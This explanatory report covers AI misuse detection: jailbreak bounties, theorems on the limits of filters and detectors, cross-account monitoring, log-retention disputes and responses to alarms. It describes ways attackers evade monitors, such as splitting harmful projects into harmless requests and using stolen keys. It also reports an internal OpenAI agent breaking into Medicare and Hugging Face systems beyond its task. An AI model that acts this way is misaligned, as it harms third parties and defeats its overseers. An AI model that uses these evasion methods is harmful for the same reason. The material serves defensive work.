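The cascade shows that a clean test result can mislead. Participants in its bounty programme found no jailbreak that got all the questions answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

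The rounds differed in other ways too. The oldest classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the newest guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop. It raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so some people may not have reported those. It also stopped counting attempts against participants' credits, which could have encouraged more attempts per idea and so lowered the measured rate.

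All these measures suggest that the newest system is harder to defeat, and it probably is, but how much harder remains very uncertain. A fairer comparison would give one group of people the same questions and rewards, and randomly assign each person to the old or the new classifiers guarding the same model.

### Why detectors miss attacks

A list of the detector's misses is more useful once someone has read them and sorted them by cause, because lowering the threshold fixes only some of them.

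Some harmful requests use ordinary words, so lowering the detector's threshold does little to catch them. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini et al., 2026), a study for the security company Cisco Talos, examined prompt logs from attackers' computers and found no sophisticated encoding. The attackers mostly just claimed to have permission, and the models complied.

Detectors can also miss a short anomaly in a long input. To check whether length is the cause, a tester can insert the same harmful passage into harmless documents of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and compare recall. If recall falls as the documents grow, the harmless text is diluting the signal from the passage.

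Harm can also be spread over many requests, and each exchange may be correctly labeled "harmless" on its own. A test set that labels exchanges separately will not record the detector's failure to catch this kind of harm, so the tester has to label the whole series.

Finally, some attackers adapt to the detector. Detectors usually perform much worse in evaluations that allow for this than on fixed test sets, as the Gemini probe did.

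### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting manipulated inputs to an image classifier is closely linked to classifying them correctly, when an attacker alters a picture slightly to get the wrong label. Developers often assume that detection is the easier task.

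Tramèr considers a detector that either labels a picture or rejects it. The detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still gives the correct label. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. If the detector accepts a picture, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that picture.

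Suppose ε is 8 and an attacker has moved a picture by 4. The detector accepts the original, which lies within 4 of the altered picture, so the search will find at least one candidate. Any candidate is within 4 of the altered picture and therefore within 8 of the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts a picture with a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

The search would take far too long to run in practice. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. A very strong claim about a detector should therefore be as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier. He checked 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One paper claimed 75% accuracy for its detector at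 a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that distance. Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and later researchers defeated many of the detectors.

The proof requires a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, such as the number of changed characters in a text. If a vendor claims that its detector handles any eight changed characters in a request, a buyer can ask whether it would be believable for a guard model to classify requests correctly despite any four. The theorem is less relevant to most jailbreaks. Changing a few characters can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so similar texts can have different correct labels, and a role-play written from scratch is not a small change to an existing text.

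### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies usually want a filter that needs much less computation than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models cannot be protected this way. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a way of producing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

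The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after division by n:

s = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes. In a toy example, n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver has to square ten times to find 2¹⁰²⁴ mod 77. The maker knows the primes, so can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and knows that 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the maker only has to calculate 2⁴ = 16. If t is a billion and the primes are very large, the solver needs a billion squarings, one after another, while the maker's shortcut is still fast.

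In the proof, a prompt that otherwise looks ordinary contains a harmful instruction hidden behind a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not.

The theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. Ball and colleagues construct the model to look for puzzles in its prompts and obey what it finds, and they acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. The filter must also be drastically faster than the model, with a running time below some fixed power of t. If that power were one half and t were a billion, the theorem would cover filters that take up to about 30,000 steps, but not one that takes half as long as the model. Finally, the theorem does not cover probes, because it assumes that the filter cannot use the model's internals. Once the model has solved the puzzle, its activations might contain a trace of the instruction that a probe could detect.

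Two further theorems cover filters that can be slower than the model, as long as they run in polynomial time. In one, the model shares a secret key with the attacker, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. Both again require a model built to cooperate with the attacker.

A final theorem concerns filters that check the response. It applies even to filters slower than the model, but only if harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. They note that if harmful responses are easy to recognise, a filter for them is easy to build, so the theorem does not rule out catching a plainly written fraudulent letter.

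Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses have often become real ones. They cite a 2016 case in which thieves took over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts by exploiting a flaw once considered theoretical. Their result is a good reason not to promise that an external filter will work for every possible model, but it doesn't predict how many attacks a particular filter will miss on a particular chatbot.

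### Whether the assumptions still hold

The theorems depend on unproven assumptions, and AI systems overturned several beliefs about hard problems in 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. None of the theorems assumes it, but the shared-key theorem needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* gives extra conditions under which the hypothesis would have implied that such functions exist. The refutation means their existence can't be proved that way, but it doesn't provide a way to reverse them.

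The main theorem assumes instead that nobody can speed up repeated squaring without knowing the primes. *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, by Guan and Montgomery, proves a separation between one-way functions and functions that resist this kind of speed-up, so confidence in one-way functions does not automatically carry over to this assumption.

Anyone who can factor n can use the maker's shortcut. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect repeated squaring. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard that depends on the difficulty of factoring. That is mildly reassuring for the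 theorem, although a shortcut that avoids factoring would also undermine it.

Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang, in *Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices*, point out that known quantum algorithms break the squaring puzzle, and they propose a replacement based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with such a puzzle. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on some problems that use specially structured lattices, but no improved attack on unstructured lattices and none that runs on ordinary computers.

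No public result up to 5 December 2026 contradicts the assumptions behind the theorems. On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser argued that, on the available evidence, the mathematical foundations of cryptography are not crumbling (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Goldwasser co-authored the filtering paper and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

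### What imperfect detection still achieves

A company can still defend a detector that misses some attacks on the ground that it makes attacks take longer. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the final Anthropic system in a combined 1,736 hours, most of a working year for one person. With only one success, the Poisson interval is wide, from about 310 to 69,000 hours per vulnerability. A skilled individual may also be much faster than the group average, as the person who needed only 30 hours was.

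Evading a detector can also make the model's answers worse, because the model has to interpret a disguised question or write a disguised answer. An attacker who cannot check the answers would not know which ones to trust. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right, but it got 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of a kind that had worked on the older classifiers. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

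The large gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, who expect that attackers can develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability. The argument based on attacker effort also weakens once a method becomes public. The first person may spend 30 hours developing a jailbreak, but others can copy it from a forum in a few minutes and use it until the company finds out and blocks it.

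## Monitoring across sessions and accounts

A detector that scores one exchange at a time cannot recognise a harmful project that a user has split into harmless requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company had shut down, describes an Iranian user who was building surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards performed less consistently when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. An honest web developer could have requested any of these tasks, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag honest developers.

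Stolen credentials cause a related problem. A business that builds on a model identifies itself with an API key, a long password that its programs send with every request. If a thief copies the key, the thief's requests arrive under the business's name. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these requests look ordinary one at a time. The theft shows only as a change in the account's behaviour. For example, an insurer's account that has only ever requested summaries of claims might suddenly request network scanners at three in the morning, at ten times its usual volume.

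### How weak evidence adds up

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine many weak signals about one account. Each exchange has a likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the exchange is if the account is being misused than if it is not. The monitor multiplies the starting odds by these ratios:

odds after n exchanges = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

Suppose the odds that an account is being misused start at 1 to 10,000, and each suspicious exchange is five times likelier under misuse.

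| Suspicious exchanges | Odds of misuse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1 to 80 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 1 to 3.2 | 24% |
| 6 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 8 | 39 to 1 | 97.5% |

No single exchange here would justify an alarm, but six together make misuse more likely than not. In practice, a monitor would add the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Each suspicious exchange adds ln 5, or 1.61, and the odds of misuse become even when the total reaches ln 10,000, or 9.21.

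The monitor also has to count exchanges that look normal, or it will eventually flag all its heaviest users. Suppose 10% of a misuser's exchanges look suspicious, compared with 2% of everyone else's. A normal-looking exchange then has a ratio of 90/98, or about 0.92, and slightly lowers the odds of misuse. If an account has six suspicious exchanges out of 20, the odds are about 1 to 2. With six out of 300, the odds are close to zero, because a harmless user who sends 300 messages will produce about six suspicious exchanges by chance.

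This is a problem when a key is stolen, because after a year of normal use the owner's good record would outweigh almost anything the thief did. A running total that cannot fall below zero, like the one Alshaalan and Rodrigues apply to tokens, solves this because past normal use cannot offset later misuse.

### What breaks the sum

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the exchanges are independent given whether the account is being misused, which is rarely true in practice. A student with one assignment on network security might ask six suspicious questions in an evening, all for the same innocent reason. If the first question already contains all the evidence, the correct odds are 1 to 2,000, and multiplying all six ratios overstates them by a factor of more than 3,000. A program that resends a request after every error causes the same mistake.

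Legitimate specialists are a harder problem because their work looks suspicious week after week. A service with a million accounts might have 100 misusers and 1,000 security professionals whose requests look just like the misusers'. With enough exchanges, the monitor can rule out nearly everyone else. But only about 9% of the remaining 1,100 accounts belong to misusers, and more exchanges of the same kind cannot raise that figure. The monitor would need different evidence, such as proof that a client has hired the account's owner to test its network.

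The same limit applies to groups of accounts. For example, a class of students working on the same security exercise may look like a coordinated campaign. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines people who use many accounts to copy a model's abilities. It proves that if harmless groups indistinguishable from colluding ones appear with probability π in a given week, no test with a false-alarm rate of α can detect more than α/π of the campaigns. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the test can detect at most 5% of campaigns.

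### Detection across many accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that combines evidence from different accounts. In their attacks, a supervising model divided security exercises into small engineering tasks and gave each one to a separate agent. A standard monitor, which scores each conversation on its own, caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds.

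Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A small language model gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder turns the conversation into an embedding, and the monitor assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre. If no centre is close enough, the conversation starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without exact duplicates.
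4. If the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads those conversations together and decides whether to refuse the current request. It also does this if the current request is suspicious enough on its own.

Suppose the monitor adds the four highest scores and the threshold is 2. Four conversations from four accounts, with scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, would trigger a joint review, although none would stand out alone. Removing duplicates also partly solves dependent evidence, since a request that a program resends ten times counts only once.

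The monitor compares each new conversation only with the cluster centres, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would be too slow for live traffic. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

The researchers hid 50 campaigns in harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing agents and ran the test five times with different background traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

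| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a looser setting with the larger background, the new monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor refused 9.01% at the same catch rate. Brown and colleagues also report earlier detection. The 99th percentile of the number of harmful steps before detection was 25.4 with the new monitor and 37.2 with a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. But they scored each missed campaign at its full length, and both monitors missed far more than 1% of campaigns, so both figures partly depend on the lengths of the missed campaigns.

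The gain in recall is modest, and the false-positive rates are too high for automatic refusals. Even 1.47% is about 29 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged. In this test, which had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, that rate would mean about 400 wrongful refusals. Live traffic probably contains a much smaller share of harmful conversations, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage narrows as the number of harmless conversations grows very large. The harmless conversations also came from general collections of agent tasks, so the test is weak evidence of how often the monitor would flag security professionals.

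Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Rewording could spread one campaign across several clusters, so the final version also checks related clusters.

In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks. People who develop a jailbreak try many similar variants, often from several accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens.

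### Recognising harm in time

A monitor can detect a harmful series of requests but raise the alarm too early or too late. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 agent transcripts. In 582 of them, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look harmless. The researchers marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the goal. In one example the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so an alarm at message 1 would interrupt harmless work and an alarm at message 71 would come after the damage.

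Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated these split-up attacks from harmless work with an AUROC of 95%. But all 17 monitor configurations were poor at raising their first alarm inside the window. The usual metrics don't show this failure because they credit an alarm anywhere in the transcript.

### How Anthropic found three operations

Anthropic's misuse report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of them were discovered in different ways.

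In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, and the hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic does not say what revealed the activity. In a separate case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks.

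In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Each time, a program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. A monitor that compares accounts can detect a pattern this regular even when the operator switches between them. Anthropic found the operation through an internal investigation and has since built detectors based on its behaviour, but does not say how long it had run.

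The third operation produced daily pro-Russian content for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of it looked like an ordinary local journalist's work, so even a complete record of the account's activity might not have seemed suspicious. Anthropic identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Again, the report does not say how long the account had been active.

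A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to another operation, in Kenya. Anthropic thus learned of two of the report's nine influence operations from outsiders, which suggests that its own monitoring misses some. The company does not estimate how many it misses, and it describes its cases as the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. Its analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 has the same gap, since the data contain only people it caught. Brown and colleagues could measure recall only because they had planted the campaigns themselves.

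### The dispute over 30 days of logs

Comparing requests over several weeks requires storing them. Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the AI company discards prompts and responses after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced an exception for Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may slightly reword the same request hundreds of times until the model complies.

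Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could in principle already add up an account's suspicion scores. But without the text of the exchanges, neither a person nor a second model can check whether six suspicious exchanges belong to the same harmful project or the same homework assignment.

Under the June policy, no employee could read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

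Many customers in regulated industries accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. According to Help Net Security, they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

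On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer, whose own staff review them. This matters to a law firm or a bank whose rules restrict who may read its files.

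Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention. Anthropic thus accepted a temporary gap in the monitoring it had called necessary in June.

A public beta followed in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each flag produces a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor responses. The cloud provider runs the monitoring for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. However, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models.

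### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the same reason as Anthropic for analysing interactions together. OpenAI was already testing the system with early customers and planned to begin the rollout in September.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
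|---|---|---|
| Location of the logs | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's |
| Encryption keys | The customer can hold them | The customer holds them if OpenAI stores the logs |
| Who reads the logs | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who receives the flags | The customer | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who can choose to share content with OpenAI |

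The main difference is what the AI company learns. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against an account, while Anthropic's announcement leaves the follow-up to the customer. Anthropic's arrangement works well when a key is stolen, because the customer is the victim and can replace the key at once. It works less well if the people who receive the flags are responsible for the misuse. OpenAI's arrangement handles that case better, but OpenAI has to judge an account without seeing what its users wrote, and an honest specialist may have to disclose confidential work to win an appeal.

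### The privacy objection

Both companies promise that their employees will not read the logs, but their software still has to, a distinction the DeepLearning.AI article points out. When the article appeared, neither company had published its exact flagging criteria or an independent audit of its design, so a hospital or law firm could not check what the software looked for or know whether the criteria would change.

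No access policy can fully prevent stored data from also being stolen or demanded by a court. In *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said that its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. It is still unclear whether a court could demand logs on a customer's own servers in a case against the AI company.

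Monitoring also harms legitimate specialists more than most users. The work of security researchers and toxicologists often looks suspicious, so a stranger is more likely to read it. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reduces this harm for large organisations, where the reader is a colleague, but it doesn't protect a freelance security researcher with a personal subscription.

The case for storing some data is still sound, since a monitor cannot combine evidence that nobody has kept, but the case for any particular retention period is weaker. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not argued for 30 days specifically, and has not said how long the new system's rolling window is. The length matters because the monitor stops counting evidence once it leaves the window. In the example above, a project that produces one suspicious exchange a week would have at most five in a 30-day window, and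 the odds would never rise above about 1 to 3.

Customers also cannot yet weigh the loss of privacy against a measured benefit. The operations in Anthropic's September report show that people spread misuse over sessions and accounts, but all except one involved older or less capable models that the June policy does not cover. They therefore provide almost no evidence of how much additional misuse the 30-day logs have helped Anthropic catch.

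## Deciding what happens after an alarm

A monitor may find misuse in a single exchange or in a month of logs, but it prevents harm only if a program or a person acts on the alarm in time:

share of harm prevented = chance of detection × chance that the response stops the harm in time

Even a perfect detector prevents no harm if the response to its alarms stops none. Suppose one company's detector catches 99% of harmful exchanges, but staff read the alarms two days later, when they can stop only 5% of the harm. Another company's detector catches only 60%, but it automatically pauses the model's response and stops 90% of the harm it detects. The second company prevents about 54% of the total harm, compared with about 5% for the first.

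| System | Chance of detection | Chance of stopping the harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms read after two days | 99% | 5% | 5% |
| Automatic pause | 60% | 90% | 54% |

A better detector would hardly help the first company. If its staff read alarms within the hour and could then stop half of the harm, the company would prevent about 50% with its current detector.

### An alarm that came eight weeks late

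In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
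|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review, far too late to stop it. But an earlier warning would have let the agency start repairing the flaw sooner, which allowed outsiders to run commands on the server without a password. OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn the agency. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency dealt with the email.

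OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The case also involved an internal agent, so it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI acts on alarms about its customers. But OpenAI was late to discover other incidents too. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that poor monitoring and alarms also kept OpenAI from noticing its agent's July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its monitoring and alarms. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

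### Why blocking single attempts is not enough

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attempts, attempts are independent, and every attempt it misses succeeds. If an alarm blocks only the attempt that triggered it, someone who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Suppose the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt. If the company closes the account at the third alarm, the attacker fails only when the detector catches the first three attempts, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Closing the account at the first alarm reduces it to 10%, but an attacker with five accounts gets five attempts and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

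Real attempts are not independent. A detector might always catch nine kinds of attack and never catch a tenth, which also averages 90% if all ten are equally common. The table compares the two cases for an attacker who tries the ten kinds in random order.

| Effect of an alarm | Success, independent attempts | Success, one kind in ten always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks that attempt only | 88% | 100% |
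| Closes the account at the third alarm | 27% | 30% |
| Closes the account at the first alarm | 10% | 10% |
| Closes each of five accounts at its first alarm | 41% | 50% |

The figures are similar, but the two cases differ greatly after the first success. If attempts are independent, the detector still catches nine in ten of the attacker's later ones. In the other case, the attacker has found a method that works every time. Anyone who copies it gets through on the first try without raising an alarm, so a rule about closing accounts has no effect on them.

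Closing accounts quickly also harms honest users. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 2,000 harmless messages a year causes one false alarm a year on average. If false alarms are independent, a company that closes accounts at the first alarm would close 63% of such accounts within a year. Waiting for the third alarm would reduce this to 8%. Several alarms in a row can also come from someone merely rephrasing a question. Anthropic tells users that editing a blocked message before retrying often helps.

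A company can instead examine an account more closely after an alarm. If stricter checks catch 99% of attempts after the first alarm, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.99¹⁹, or 26%. Closing the account at the third alarm gives about the same protection, but closer examination lets honest users keep their access. However, it also lets the attacker keep trying, and the probability of success rises to 67% after 100 attempts.

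OpenAI uses a version of this approach for some GPT-5.6 models. When an account has sent many potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, extra checks may temporarily run on all its requests, whatever the subject. Further risky activity can keep the checks running longer.

### From a log entry to a shutdown

Companies have many responses to choose from. The speeds below are typical ones and depend on how a company organises its work.

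| Response | Speed | Can the company undo it? | Who bears a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Immediate, but stops nothing | Yes, by deleting the record | The user, through some loss of privacy |
| Ask a clarifying question | One extra message | Yes | The user, who has to explain |
| Abstain | Before the user sees any text | Yes, the user can try again | The user, who gets no answer |
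| Stop the output midway | Seconds | Partly, since the user has seen some text | The user, who may pay for half an answer |
| Hand over to a less capable model | Seconds | Yes, the user can switch back | The user, who may get a worse answer |
| Require an identity check | Minutes to weeks | Yes, but the user has already disclosed personal data | Users without the right documents |
| Send to human review | Hours or days | No, the reviewer has already read the text | The user and the company's staff |
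| Suspend the account | Immediate once decided | Yes, but not the lost working time | The account holder, or a whole organisation |
| Notify the authorities | Hours to weeks | Hardly | The person reported |
| Withdraw a feature or model | Minutes or hours | Yes | Everyone who uses it |

OWASP says logging alone can be enough when the detector's confidence is low or the possible harm is negligible. Anthropic used logging alone when it tested its probe-based cascade on live traffic.

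A clarifying question is little trouble for honest users. The system administrator with the restarting machine could say who owns it. But an attacker can lie in reply, so a question works better for resolving confusion than for stopping an attack.

A system abstains when it withholds an answer, which it can do after an extra check. OpenAI tells users of its coding agent, Codex, when a check is delaying a GPT-5.6 response. If the response passes, the user receives it. Otherwise, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown". Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model.

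Stopping an answer midway limits how much harmful text the user gets, but a false alarm can cost the user money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that customers pay for the input and any text they received before the block. If Fable 5 blocks a request before writing anything, Anthropic charges the customer in three categories, including biology, but not in cybersecurity. It charges in those three to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says that those categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

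### Handing a request to a weaker model

Fable 5 passes many blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. As of autumn 2026, biology requests went to Opus 5 and requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques went to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model wrote the answer. A biology student who triggers a false alarm may still get a good explanation, while an attacker loses the stronger model's help.

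The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, the original message may trigger another handover if it is still in the conversation. On Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude, handovers are off by default. The API reports a blocked request with a stop reason in a reply marked as successful, so software that checks only for errors could mistake a refusal for a finished answer.

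OpenAI used a similar method in spring 2026. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, Codex sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2 and, after repeated flags, could send all of an account's requests there.

Users need to know about the change, because otherwise they may mistake a weak answer for the best the model can do. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic planned to limit the model's effectiveness, without telling the user, on some requests about developing advanced language models. The software developer Willison recorded that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible handover.

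Visible responses weaken security because an attacker learns from each block which version of a prompt failed. A hidden reduction in quality reveals less, but it deceives every honest user whose request the detector wrongly flags, and users who don't know about the reduction can't appeal it.

### Reviewers, suspensions and withdrawals

Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier lacks, but they are slow. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the 5,050 daily alarms in the earlier threshold example would take about 420 hours a day. Companies can reserve human review for the decisions that are hardest to reverse and let software impose brief delays.

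Suspension can affect people who did nothing suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business attaches a separate identifier to each customer's requests, OpenAI may cut off only the customer concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation, so a homework service with 10,000 pupils could lose access because of one of them. A business suspended for seven days can contact support if it needs access back sooner.

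Reporting a user to the authorities is among the hardest steps to reverse, because the company can correct its report but cannot control what investigators do with it. The authorities can also initiate contact, and Anthropic processes demands for user data from police and governments, including emergency requests.

A company can also withdraw a model or feature, but this affects everyone who uses it, not just the user of one session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a pause in access to a model built for long tasks, after staff saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use that the tests before deployment had missed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI then added a monitor that tracks how a whole session develops and can pause it if the model appears to be bypassing an instruction or safety boundary.

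For an agent, the response has to cover the whole session, because the agent can keep acting after the system blocks one message. OWASP advises companies to stop agents from outside, for example by cancelling their passwords or isolating the computer they run on, so that the stop works even if an agent doesn't follow instructions. OpenAI recommends that developers check each sensitive action before the agent carries it out. If the check is unavailable, the system should deny the action.

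### Matching the response to the cause

In the opening example, the harmless Swahili question about goat feed and the scrambled jailbreak both scored above the threshold, but they need opposite responses. The company should answer the farmer, perhaps with a warning that the model is less reliable in Swahili. It should block the jailbreak and count the alarm against the account that sent it.

An anomaly score alone cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from adversarial ones, so a high score can trigger a second check instead of a block. If the input is only unfamiliar, the system can ask a question or abstain, as in the research on poor model-written summaries.

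Prompt injection needs a different response because the user is the intended victim. When the hotel agent reads a review that contains a planted instruction, the system can remove the passage and continue the search. OWASP lists this kind of cleaning as a possible response. Blocking the whole request would protect the user from the Hotel Aurora but leave them without a recommendation.

The company should also avoid counting such an alarm against the user. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user did not type can trigger a block. If these alarms led to suspension, somebody could get strangers suspended by planting instructions on a popular web page.

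With a stolen API key, a customer who receives the flag can replace the key, which stops the thief without closing the account.

### The cost of wrong blocks

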